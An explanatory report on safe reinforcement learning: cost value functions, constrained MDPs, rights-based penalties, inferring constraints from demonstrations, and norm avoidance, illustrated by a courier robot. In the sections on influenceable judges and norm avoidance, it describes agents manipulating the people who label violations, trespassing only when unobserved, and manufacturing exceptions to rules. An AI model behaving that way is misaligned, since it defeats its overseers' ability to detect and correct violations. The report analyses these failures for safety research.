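# Partial and auxiliary value functions as penalties for constraint and rights violations in reinforcement learning

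## What it means to give violations their own value function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the designer chooses, such as one point for each parcel a delivery robot drops off. Designers usually also want the program to avoid certain things, such as hitting a pedestrian or crossing someone's garden without permission. One way to do this is to have the program learn two forecasts for every action, one of how much reward it will bring and one of how much violation it will lead to. The program can then use the second forecast as a penalty on the first, or as a reason to reject the action altogether.

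Both forecasts are value functions, the standard tool of reinforcement learning. A forecast of violations is a partial value function because it covers only part of what the designer cares about. A related technique measures the program's side effects using auxiliary value functions, which are forecasts for goals the program is not pursuing.

### States, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the two as interacting in steps. At each step the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The environment responds with a reward r and a new state. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for picking actions, and it may be random, giving each action some probability. This set-up is a Markov decision process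 (MDP). "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single delivery trip, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. If episodes are sure to end, the designer can instead set γ = 1, which leaves rewards undiscounted.

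The reward value function is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on:

Q_R(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and a, then following π

Here E stands for the average over all random outcomes. The letter Q is conventional, and writers often call the function a Q-function.

The same chapter gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Without discounting, a run with seven cans and no rescue has a return of 7, and so does a run with ten cans and one rescue. Treating these runs as equal is acceptable if a rescue is a nuisance of known severity, but much less so if the bad event is an injury, because one cannot tell from the return alone how often the event happens.

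In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) consider a chemical plant that may explode, where the natural reward is the plant's yield. They think it inappropriate to measure the harm of an explosion in the same number as yield when human lives are at stake. They also object on practical grounds that a large negative reward will generally steer the agent away from the explosion, but the designer still does not know how probable an explosion is under the resulting policy.

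### A separate signal for violations

The remedy is a second signal. Alongside the reward, the environment (or a person, or another program) issues a cost c, which is positive when the agent violates a constraint or a right and zero otherwise. The cost value function has the same form as the reward value function, with cost in the place of reward:

Q_C(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ], starting from s and a, then following π

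*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) introduces it this way. In practice the agent rarely has the exact Q_C, so it uses a learned approximation, usually a neural network, called a cost critic or safety critic.

With two signals the designer can state the task as a constrained problem. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy from the start of an episode, and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The task is then:

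maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the budget, the largest expected cost a policy may incur. An MDP with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the usual reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) still starts from the same two sums and the same inequality. A designer concerned with several kinds of violation can give each its own cost signal and budget.

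### The courier robot

For example, a courier robot at a depot chooses among three routes to deliver a parcel. Crossing a private garden has an expected return of 10 and a violation probability of 0.2. Using the pavement has an expected return of 8 and a violation probability of 0.02. Going the long way round has an expected return of 5 and never leads to a violation. A violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The robot makes one decision per episode, there is no discounting, and the returns are averages over all trips, including those that end early.

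For each route, Q_R is the expected return and Q_C is the expected cost, which is the probability of a violation times its cost of 1. The last three columns of the table show Q_R − λQ_C, where λ is the weight the designer gives to one unit of cost.

| Route | Q_R | Q_C | Q_R − λQ_C at λ = 5 | at λ = 20 | at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private garden | 10 | 0.2 | 9 | 6 | −30 |
| Pavement | 8 | 0.02 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 4 |
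| Long way | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a penalty of 5 the robot crosses the garden, at 20 it takes the pavement, and at 200 it goes the long way round.

In the constrained version of the problem, suppose the budget is d = 0.05. Always crossing the garden exceeds this budget, while always using the pavement leaves some of it unused. The best policy is to cross the garden on one trip in six and use the pavement on the others. Its expected cost is (1/6 × 0.2) + (5/6 × 0.02) = 0.05, and its expected return is about 8.33, against 8 for the pavement alone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits Altman with the result that an optimal policy in a CMDP may have to be random. The survey mentions this in connection with several constraints, but the courier example shows that a single constraint is enough.

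Whether such randomization is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. It is fine if the cost is wear on the robot's wheels, but if the cost is trespass, the garden's owner may reasonably object to the robot entering on one trip in six because its budget allows it.

### Why the two forecasts can be subtracted

The table relies on the fact that the value of "reward minus λ times cost" is the same thing as the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost. Suppose a designer had only one signal, the penalised reward r − λc. Its value function under policy π would be

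E[ (r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + γ²(r₂ − λc₂) + … ]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the reward terms and the cost terms can go into separate brackets:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] − λ E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] = Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)

Kushwaha and colleagues give the same identity for the return of a whole policy. It is exact as long as both forecasts use the same discount factor and are for the same policy.

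Forecasts of return and cost hold only for the policy they assume. Suppose the courier first decides whether to accept a job, and its current policy is to cross the garden whenever it accepts. Its forecasts for accepting are then a return of 10 and a cost of 0.2. At λ = 20, the return minus λ times the cost is 6, which is correct if the courier keeps crossing the garden, but it would get 7.6 by switching to the pavement. When a change in λ changes the agent's later choices, the agent has to re-estimate its forecasts for earlier choices. A designer also cannot compute the best possible return and the lowest possible cost separately and then subtract, since there may be no single policy that achieves both.

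If the penalised reward gives the same values, one may ask why anyone should keep two forecasts. There are three practical reasons.

Separate forecasts let the designer change the penalty weight λ without restarting training. If λ goes from 5 to 20, the agent recomputes the difference between the two forecasts with the new weight and can immediately pick better actions, whereas every value stored in a single merged forecast would be wrong. The two forecasts may then need updating, as in the job offer example, but what the agent has learned about how much each event counts as a violation remains valid. This matters a lot for methods that adjust λ throughout training.

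People can also inspect a separate forecast of violations. At λ = 20, a merged value of 6 could describe a route that returns 10 and leads to a violation one time in five, or a route that returns 6 and never leads to one. Someone who has to approve the robot for use on public streets needs to know which it is, and can tell directly from Q_C if the estimate is accurate.

Finally, the agent can use Q_C as a veto. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic that estimates the probability of a future failure, and give zero probability to any action whose estimate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the courier could not cross the garden and would take the pavement. If a delivery through the garden returned 1,000, its penalised value at λ = 20 would be 996, and a courier using the penalty would cross. The veto would still prevent the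 crossing, because it does not depend on the reward.

Srinivasan and colleagues use this independence. Their agent trains a critic to recognize failure in a setting where failures do little harm, then keeps that critic while it learns a new task. They report substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with standard methods in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robotic hand.

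A veto with a threshold of 0.05 is stricter than a budget of 0.05 because it applies to each action separately. The budget applies to the average over trips, so it allows an occasional crossing of the garden.

### Four different requirements

"The robot should not violate people's rights" can mean several things once someone has to write it down. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, list four requirements that appear in the literature. Let D be the total cost that the agent runs up in one episode. For violations, the four are:

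- a budget on expected cost: the average of D over many episodes is at most d
- a limit on the probability of any violation: the share of episodes with D above zero is at most δ, the violation probability that the designer tolerates
- a limit on the worst tail: the average of D over, say, the worst 5% of episodes stays below some value
- no violation ever: D is zero with probability 1.

The tail average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Jiang and colleagues use a variant, the expected amount by which D exceeds a fixed limit.

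For the courier, the budget and the probability limit are equivalent, because each trip costs either 0 or 1 and the expected cost is therefore the probability of a violation. The tail limit is tighter because it averages the cost of only the worst 5% of trips. On the pavement, 2% of trips end in a violation, so the worst 5% consist of that 2% and another 3% without a violation, and their average cost is 0.4. Under the lottery, which crosses the garden one time in six, all of the worst 5% are violations, so their average cost is 1. A tail limit of 0.5 would therefore allow the pavement and exclude the lottery. Only the long way satisfies a requirement that violations never occur.

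When measuring tail risk, it matters which quantity's distribution is used. Much of the older work on risk concerns bad outcomes of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki report that in their grid-world experiment every policy had the same worst-case return, and that a policy that ran into the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that reached the goal as fast as possible. Limiting the variance of returns would therefore not have kept the agent out of the dangerous states.

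A limit on damage in every episode and a limit on average damage differ more when an agent can do damage more than once per episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example in which an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then stops. If the limit c applies only to average damage, the paper's policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step. With c = 5, the two policies have the same expected return and the same average damage. But under the random policy, one episode in six has no damage, and about 13% of episodes have more than 10 units, over twice the limit. Going left exactly five times would also satisfy the average limit, but that limit gives the agent no reason to prefer this steadier policy, which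 also requires it to keep count of the damage so far.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes a stricter budget to deal with part of this problem. The expected future cost must stay within a limit after every possible sequence of events, not only at the start. This would rule out the courier's lottery, because the expected cost is 0.05 averaged over all trips but 0.2 once the robot has turned into the garden.

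Forbidding all violations is the easiest requirement to state but the hardest to meet. In its general form, given in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the total cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than a limit on the average or tail of the cost. Some applications call for it. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. However, the requirement can be met only if a safe option exists. The courier has one only because the example gives the long way a violation probability of exactly zero. Geibel and Wysotzki think that dangerous states cannot, in general, be avoided completely, so they ask the designer to name a tolerable risk.

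### From expected cost to the violation rate

Most algorithms use expected cost because it is a sum over time steps, and value functions estimate expected sums. The people whom the robot might harm are more likely to ask for the violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one violation. A short argument connects the two measures.

Suppose each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting. Then D is the number of violations in the episode. In an episode with no violation, D is 0. In an episode with one or more, D is at least 1. So D is never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 if any violation occurred and 0 if none did. Taking averages on both sides gives

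violation rate = P(D ≥ 1) ≤ E[D]

A policy whose expected cost is at most 0.05 therefore has a violation rate of at most 5%. When a violation ends the episode, as it does for the courier, D is at most 1 and the violation rate equals the expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this equality and use it to treat risk as a value function in its own right.

When episodes continue after a violation, the bound can be loose. A robot that commits ten violations in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, has an expected cost of 0.1 and a violation rate of 0.01. It would exceed a cost budget of 0.05 but meet a 5% limit on the violation rate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out more generally that a suitable cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of violation, but that constraining expected cost is not equivalent to constraining that probability.

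Discounting is a more serious problem, because it breaks the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted cost. If all violations happened that late, a policy could meet a discounted budget of 0.05 with a violation rate of nearly 14%. Many papers routinely discount the cost. Srinivasan and colleagues do too, although they describe their critic as an estimate of the probability of failure. The critic's output approximates that probability reasonably well when failures come soon after the action that causes them, but is too low when they come late.

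The expected cost is an upper bound on the probability of a violation only if every violation has a cost of at least 1. If a designer grades violations by severity and gives a minor one a cost of 0.1, an expected cost of 0.05 could mean a minor violation in half of all episodes.

### Where the idea comes from

The constrained problem is older than its use for safety. The publisher's description of Altman's book describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. An earlier paper, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, developed the theory for discounted costs and showed how to compute optimal policies by linear programming. In a paper that first appeared in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki added the probability of reaching a dangerous state as a second value function that an agent can learn from experience. The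 term "safety critic" was in use by 2020, when Srinivasan and colleagues published their method and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* proposed a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure to make the agent more cautious.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that an AI system should predict which of its plans would violate someone's rights and express the prediction as an expected penalty. They remark in a footnote that in reinforcement learning this penalty would be a "partial Q-function" of the policy. In this report's notation, it is Q_C, with a cost signal that depends on what a court or similar body would decide.

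## Deciding what counts as a violation and who labels it

Before an agent can forecast violations, someone has to supply the cost signal. For the courier robot, the signal could come from a map of property boundaries, a complaint form for garden owners, or a program trained on past complaints. An error in the signal carries over into the forecast, the penalty and the violation rate that the designer measures.

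### The form of the signal

If the robot spends ten time steps in a garden, the designer can count one violation or ten. Counting time steps gives the robot a reason to leave quickly, which suits harms that grow with time, such as blocking a doorway. But the total then depends on the length of the route as well as on the conduct. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, discusses a signal that stays on for the rest of the episode, so that a longer path looks like a worse offence. The remedy is to carry forward the worst single value on the path instead of a sum. With costs written as positive numbers, the forecast for an action then moves towards

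max( c, Q_C(s′, a′) )  instead of  c + γQ_C(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If c is always 0 or 1, this estimates the probability of at least one violation, because the first violation brings the value to 1 and later ones add nothing. The drawback is that a robot already in the garden has no reason to leave.

Ending the episode at the first violation also makes the violation count only once, but it affects the return. A robot that loses a point for every minute on the road stops losing points when the episode ends. If it would lose more points in the remaining minutes than it would earn for the delivery, trespassing raises its return. The robot also gets no practice in what to do after a violation, such as leaving the garden and shutting the gate.

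Next, the designer has to decide whether to weight all violations equally. If the budget is meant to limit the probability of a violation, the least serious one should have a weight of 1 and the others more. With trespass at 1 and injury at 100, a budget of 0.05 allows trespass on 5% of trips or an injury on one trip in 2,000. The agent may use up the budget on either, which is a reason to keep a separate signal and budget for each right. However, each signal then needs its own labels, and serious violations are usually rare. Alcaraz learns one forecast per norm and adds them up, but notes that a designer who wants some norms to take priority can weight the forecasts or compare them in order of importance.

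### Rights, and the courts that interpret them

To decide which acts should count as violations, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose starting from negative human rights, which protect people from interference, rather than positive rights, which entitle them to something, such as education. Any actor can respect a negative right by not interfering, whereas the state is the natural provider of positive rights. They argue that there is no reason to oblige every AI system to provide health care or a pension.

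Bajgar and Horenovsky also favor rights because binding international rules need values that most countries already accept, and "human values" as a whole are too disputed and poorly defined. Practically every country gives some protection to life, physical security and property, often through criminal law. They make no moral argument for these rights, since countries can agree on the protections while disagreeing on the reasons. They would leave the exact list to an international convention, which could later add new rights or new holders of rights, such as animals.

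The rights limit how an agent can pursue some other goal. A household robot whose goal is to keep a house clean could achieve it by getting rid of the inhabitants. The rights exclude such solutions, and the same rights can apply to robots with very different goals.

A right to property does not, on its own, determine whether a courier may cut across an unfenced lawn, so Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour, real or hypothetical, as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge that it is. This system consists of courts, possibly together with a specialised international agency. The adjudicator identifies the relevant rights, decides whether the behaviour interferes with them, and counts any interference as a violation only if it is not justified on legally permissible grounds.

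Court rulings suit machine learning because a court has to reach a definite answer, and a classifier needs definite labels. Courts would hear only a small fraction of cases. For the rest, the AI system would predict the ruling before acting, much as a company's lawyers do now.

Most rights are qualified, meaning that the law allows restrictions under stated conditions or when another right or a public interest weighs more. An act that restricts a qualified right can therefore have a cost of 1 in some circumstances and 0 in others, so whoever or whatever labels it needs to know the circumstances. For example, a robot that enters a garden to let an ambulance pass has probably not violated anything. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. They always take precedence, so an act that infringes one has a cost of 1 whatever the circumstances.

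Even an absolute right does not require the agent to avoid every conceivable risk. Almost any action has some tiny chance of causing harm, so such a requirement would leave the agent unable to act. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that the law always applies a penalty once the prohibited act has occurred, but the penalty is finite, so an agent can include it in ordinary expected-value calculations.

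The proposal adds a scale of severity to the court's yes-or-no decision. A plan that risks cutting off someone's little finger gets a lower penalty than one with the same risk of killing them, and a plan that risks several deaths gets an even higher one. The system would block plans whose expected penalty is above a threshold and discourage the others in proportion to the risk.

### Where the labels could come from

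Bajgar and Horenovsky consider several sources of training data and expect that a system would need to combine them. The main ones are:

| Source | What it offers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Ratings of the system's own behaviour, real or hypothetical | Hard to supply in large enough quantities |
| Case law | Descriptions of conduct with a ruling, sometimes with a penalty | Past defendants are mainly people, governments and legal entities; old rulings reflect old biases |
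| Statutes and regulations | Explicit criteria, which designers can update more easily | Too abstract without cases that apply them |
| Formal rules | Precise limits, such as a minimum distance from people | May miss the subtler meaning of a right |
| Observed behaviour | What people avoid while they pursue their goals | People also avoid things that are merely unpleasant for themselves |
| Text corpora | Language models with a broad grasp of legal and moral concepts | Not robust in 2023, and not grounded in the physical world |

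Case law looks like the most promising source, with more than 60,000 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights alone. But courts often describe the facts in a way that favours their conclusion, so a model may learn to recognise how a court writes when it is about to find a violation. That would not help the model judge a plan that no court has written about. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention an early system for predicting rulings that drew criticism for relying on documents released with the decisions.

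They expect most labels to come from private firms that estimate what the official system would decide. The agent would then predict a firm's estimate of a ruling, and could be wrong because either the firm misjudged the court or the agent misjudged the firm. If the sources conflict, they want the system to ask a human or refrain from acting.

The article is a proposal, and its only experiment is an informal trial with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The authors asked GPT-3 about a recommender system that shows users conspiracy videos to make them more predictable, and it replied that this violates freedom of thought. They offer this as an illustration and do not measure accuracy.

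They also discuss the utilitarian objection that constraints can prevent the best outcome, and reply that few acceptable ethical theories recommend futures with extensive rights violations. Other objections they discuss are that international negotiation could weaken the list of rights and that judges could gain too much influence over regulation. Some rulings may also remain unpredictable because they depend on which judges sit. Alcaraz cites research that found people hold humans and machines to different moral standards. If so, labels taken from human conduct, or from cases with human defendants, could be systematically wrong for a robot.

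### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Researchers in inverse constrained reinforcement learning have tested one of these sources, observed behaviour, in some detail. The designer knows the reward, watches experts, and asks which constraints would explain why they passed up available reward.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into a calculation. They assume that experts choose among the permitted courses of action at random, with a strong preference for high returns. In its simplest form the assumption is:

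P(route) = exp(return of the route) / sum of exp(return) over all permitted routes

Suppose a human courier has the same three routes as the robot, with returns of 10 for the garden, 8 for the pavement and 5 for the third route, and takes the pavement on all five trips. If every route is permitted, the formula gives the pavement a probability of only 0.12 per trip, because the garden has a higher return. If the garden is off limits, the probability rises to 0.95. The five trips are therefore much more likely if the courier believes the garden is off limits.

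*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the algorithm repeats this step. It starts with no constraints and keeps banning the state and action whose ban most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. Without a limit, it would ban too much. Banning the long way as well raises the pavement's probability from 0.95 to 1, although the courier probably avoided the long way only because it is slow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual correction, a term that penalises the number of constraints. In the example, banning the garden improves the logarithm of the likelihood by about 10.4 over five trips, and banning the long way adds about 0.24. If the penalty is 1 per ban, the algorithm bans only the garden.

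The calculation also assumes that the demonstrators never break the constraint. If the courier crosses the garden even once, that trip has zero probability under a ban on the garden, so the algorithm can no longer infer the ban. Bajgar and Horenovsky would look for evidence in ordinary human conduct, where lapses are common. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle, where lapses are less of a problem.

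For larger problems, researchers replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent to maximise reward under the current guess at the constraint. The outer loop trains a classifier to distinguish the states this agent visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the next guess. The first agent, trained without constraints, would cross the garden and the expert would not, so the classifier would mark the garden as forbidden. According to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), existing methods may need a large number of demonstrations.

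Some methods also need examples of violations, which are dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate them with a learned model of the robot's motion, which they fit only to safe demonstrations. They take a short stretch of a demonstration, vary the expert's actions slightly, and use the model to predict the result. If the predicted return is higher than the expert's, they treat the varied version as a probable violation. They prove that this inference is correct if the expert is perfectly optimal and the model is exact, and acknowledge that neither holds in practice.

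Their main test of the inferred boundaries used four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each method by dividing the area that was both marked unsafe and truly unsafe by the total area that was either, so a perfect match scores 1. The new method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method that had additional data, some of it possibly from unsafe behaviour. Every method had to mark 15% of the map as unsafe, so the score measures how well it located the unsafe area but hardly tests whether it could estimate that area's size.

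In five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the new constraints had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than agents trained with the earlier method's constraints. One four-legged robot still spent about 15 of 1,000 time steps in forbidden states, down from 82, and its result also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave their system the general form of the constraint, so it had to estimate only the position of a boundary. It estimated −2.05, but the true value was −3. They link the error to demonstrations that fit the assumption of optimality less well.

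All these methods can show at most what experts avoid. A courier who avoids a garden because of the dog leaves the same record as one who avoids it out of respect for the owner's property, but only the second courier's behavior is evidence about a right. Zhang and colleagues also assume a known reward in their main tests, but outside a simulator we seldom know what a person was trying to achieve.

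### Inferring a shared standard from many people's preferences

Preference learning avoids the need for expert demonstrations. People see two recordings of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. This is harder with a large group, because its members want different things. Lin and Brown (2026) ask in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* whether a safety standard that all members share can be recovered from their mixed answers.

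Lin and Brown treat each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. If the personal reward at each step is between −m and m, the personal totals of two recordings of L steps can differ by at most 2Lm. If K is larger than 2Lm, everyone therefore prefers a safe recording to an unsafe one, whatever their personal rewards. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward function fitted to an unlimited number of these preferences also ranks every safe recording above every unsafe one.

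The fitted function also includes users' personal tastes. If one group supplies enough of the answers, the function reproduces that group's whole ranking, and a robot that added it to a new task reward would be drawn towards the group's favourite destinations as well as away from danger. Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of skills instead of extracting a cost. Their program sorts the answers by the kind of user who seems to have given them, and each skill behaves as one kind of user would like. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these skills using only the task reward, and the agent stays safe because every available skill is safe.

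They tested two versions in six simulated environments, scaling the costs so that an agent trained on the task reward alone has a cost of 1.00. The two versions had average costs of 0.03 and 0.02. Their returns were 0.93 and 0.92, where 1.00 is the return of a method with access to the true safety signal. Mixing the fitted function with the task reward in equal parts gave a cost of 0.05 and a return of 0.82.

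A program generated all the preference labels from known reward functions that built in a shared standard, so these numbers do not show that real crowds share one. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, costs rose while task returns stayed largely the same, so a designer who watched only the return would have missed the increase.

One of the comparison methods, which learned only from answers about safety, reached a cost of 0.01 with a return of 1.04. This may be the most useful result for anyone who wants a separate forecast of violations. Asking people directly which of two behaviours is safer, where possible, seems better than inferring the answer from their general preferences, and it produces a signal that people can inspect.

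### Hazards that nobody labels, and judges who can be influenced

A hazard that the violation signal omits carries no penalty. If the courier robot's signal covers trespass but not injuries to pets, the robot will predict no violation from running over a sleeping cat. The measured violation rate will also stay low, because it is computed from the same signal. People can detect the omission only through records that do not depend on the signal, such as complaints, insurance claims, or a sample of trips reviewed without a checklist.

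An agent's representation of its situation can also leave out a hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A robot that learned from delivery times which details to remember may not remember whether a gate had a "private" sign. Correct labels would then appear random given what it remembers, and its forecast for each gate would settle near the average for all gates.

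If people provide the labels, the agent may be able to influence them. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard this as one of the main open problems of their proposal. An AI system that must act as the adjudicators would approve has an incentive to manipulate them until they approve of whatever it does. The courier could get a similar result without contacting a judge, by crossing gardens only when the owners are out. Comparing complaints with the robot's position log could reveal this, since complaints would fall while the number of logged crossings stayed the same.

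The article suggests separating the plans that are judged from the plans that are carried out. The system describes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw then determines whether the plan may proceed. If it proceeds, the supervisors check whether the prediction was accurate. If it is blocked, a later and better-equipped panel judges it from the description. The plan's effects cannot have swayed this panel, because the plan was never carried out. The article also proposes letting adjudicators revise old judgments when long-term effects or past deception come to light. It tests neither idea and concedes that a system might still influence the later panel.

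### Norm avoidance

Qualified rights and other rules with exceptions create a further problem because an agent can sometimes trigger the exception itself. Suppose the courier may cross the garden when the pavement is blocked. It could then block the pavement with its own trolley and cross. Its cost for crossing falls from 0.2 to 0, so the penalised value of the garden is 10 at every λ, and increasing the penalty will not keep the courier out.

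Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and gives an example from a version of Pac-Man. The player must not eat ghosts, but it may protect itself by eating an orange ghost that is next to it. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the player gains by seeking out orange ghosts.

In the thesis's terms, a norm is defeated when an exception applies. Conduct that the norm would otherwise forbid is non-compliant, and it is a violation only if the norm has not been defeated. Norm avoidance is non-compliance with a defeated norm, unless the agent has a good excuse. There are two:

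- something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to the goal
- the agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and had no compliant path that would have left the norm in force.

The wording of the formal definition appears to require both excuses at once, but the test cases accept either, which is clearly the intention.

To apply the idea, the agent must determine whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz has the agent learn another value function that predicts whether each norm will be defeated. The agent is responsible if another available action had a lower forecast of defeat than the one it chose. The thesis then compares three methods that rank the agent's objectives in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied.

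Alcaraz tried them on six small deterministic problems. The problems cover all possible combinations of three factors: whether the agent caused the exception, whether a compliant alternative exists, and whether causing the exception also serves a second goal. In one problem, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It earns the most reward by waiting at a stop to collect more passengers, then speeding to make up the time.

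| Method | What comes before reward | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Nothing | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Violations, then non-compliance after exceptions the agent caused | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, then reaching the goals, then any other non-compliance | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but excusing exceptions caused on a compliant path to another goal | 6 of 6 |

All three ranked methods make the tram leave on time. Lex fails in a case where an obstacle blocks the road and a car drives on the pavement although a detour exists. According to Alcaraz, both Lex and Lex-C fail in a case about a household energy system that may buy from the national grid only after taking less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. The system takes less to help its neighbours, then buys from the grid. Alcaraz thinks it should be free to do so but accepts that others may disagree, and on their view Lex-C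 gives the right answer.

The problems are tiny, and their author decided which answers were correct, so the scores show that the methods do what he designed them to do. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to write a list of the agent's legitimate goals. None of the methods deals with agents that create exceptions for one another.

An ordinary violation count does not reveal norm avoidance, because the avoided norm is not in force when the agent disregards it. The designer also has to count how often exceptions to the norm apply. For example, if late trams are exempt from a speed limit, and trams run late more often after training than before and then speed, they have probably learned to run late in order to use the exemption.

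## Learning the cost value function

Once each step of experience has a cost, an agent can learn Q_C with the same methods it uses for Q_R. The designer still has to choose what Q_C measures and which future behaviour it assumes. Violations are also rare, and the resulting errors tend to make actions look safer than they are.

### The Bellman equation and the training loop

An agent could estimate Q_C by waiting for each episode to end and adding up its costs. Most methods instead rely on the fact that a forecast made now should agree with the forecast made one step later. Taking the first cost out of the sum that defines Q_C leaves a discounted sum that starts at the next state, which gives the Bellman equation for cost:

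Q_C(s, a) = E[ c + γQ_C(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action that policy π picks in s′

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train a cost critic on this equation. They note that costs are a by-product of actions the agent takes for reward, so their target averages the cost value over the policy's next actions. The standard method for rewards instead uses the next action with the highest value.

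To train a neural network, the designer turns the equation into a loss. For a recorded step from s to s′, the target is

y = c + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q̄_C(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and the bar marks an older copy of the critic. If the episode ends at s′, the target is just c. The temporal-difference loss is the average of (Q_C(s, a) − y)² over many recorded steps. Training then repeats the following loop:

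1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each step as (s, a, r, c, s′), with a mark if the episode ended.
2. The program draws a random batch of stored steps.
3. It computes the target y for each step in the batch.
4. It adjusts the critic's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
5. It moves the older copy a little towards the current critic. Without this copy, every adjustment would also shift the targets.
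6. It trains the reward critic in the same way and updates the policy using both critics.

For the courier robot, which makes one decision per trip, a table can replace the network. Step 4 then moves the estimate part of the way towards the observed cost. Suppose the estimate for the garden starts at 0 and each update moves it a tenth of the way. A trip with a violation raises it to 0.1, and a trip without one then lowers it to 0.09. In the long run it averages the correct value, 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Smaller adjustments would reduce the noise but slow learning.

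The choice of loss matters when violations are rare. Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the targets, while minimizing absolute error would give the median, which is 0 for any event with a probability below one half. Zhang and Guo also add a small multiple of Q_C² to their loss to prevent overestimates. If the values were stored in a table, a multiple of 0.1 would lower the garden's estimate from 0.2 to about 0.18. The evidence discussed below suggests that forecasts are already more often too low than too high.

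If a limit applies to the total cost of an episode, the agent has to count the costs it has already incurred as well as those it predicts. Zhang and Guo add the two and compare the sum with the limit. However, they discount future costs but not past ones, so the sum is too low when the remaining costs lie far ahead.

### Sums, probabilities and worst values

The equation above counts every violation. If the designer wants the probability of at least one, and c is always 0 or 1, a factor of (1 − c) stops the counting after the first:

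Q_C(s, a) = E[ c + (1 − c)γQ_C(s′, a′) ]

When c is 1, the second term disappears and the target is 1, whatever happens later. When c is 0, the target is the forecast for the next state. A robot with a 0.1 chance of a violation at each of ten steps has an expected cost of 1, but its probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

This rule is the same as taking the larger of c and the next forecast. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* gets the same probability by ending the episode at the first failure.

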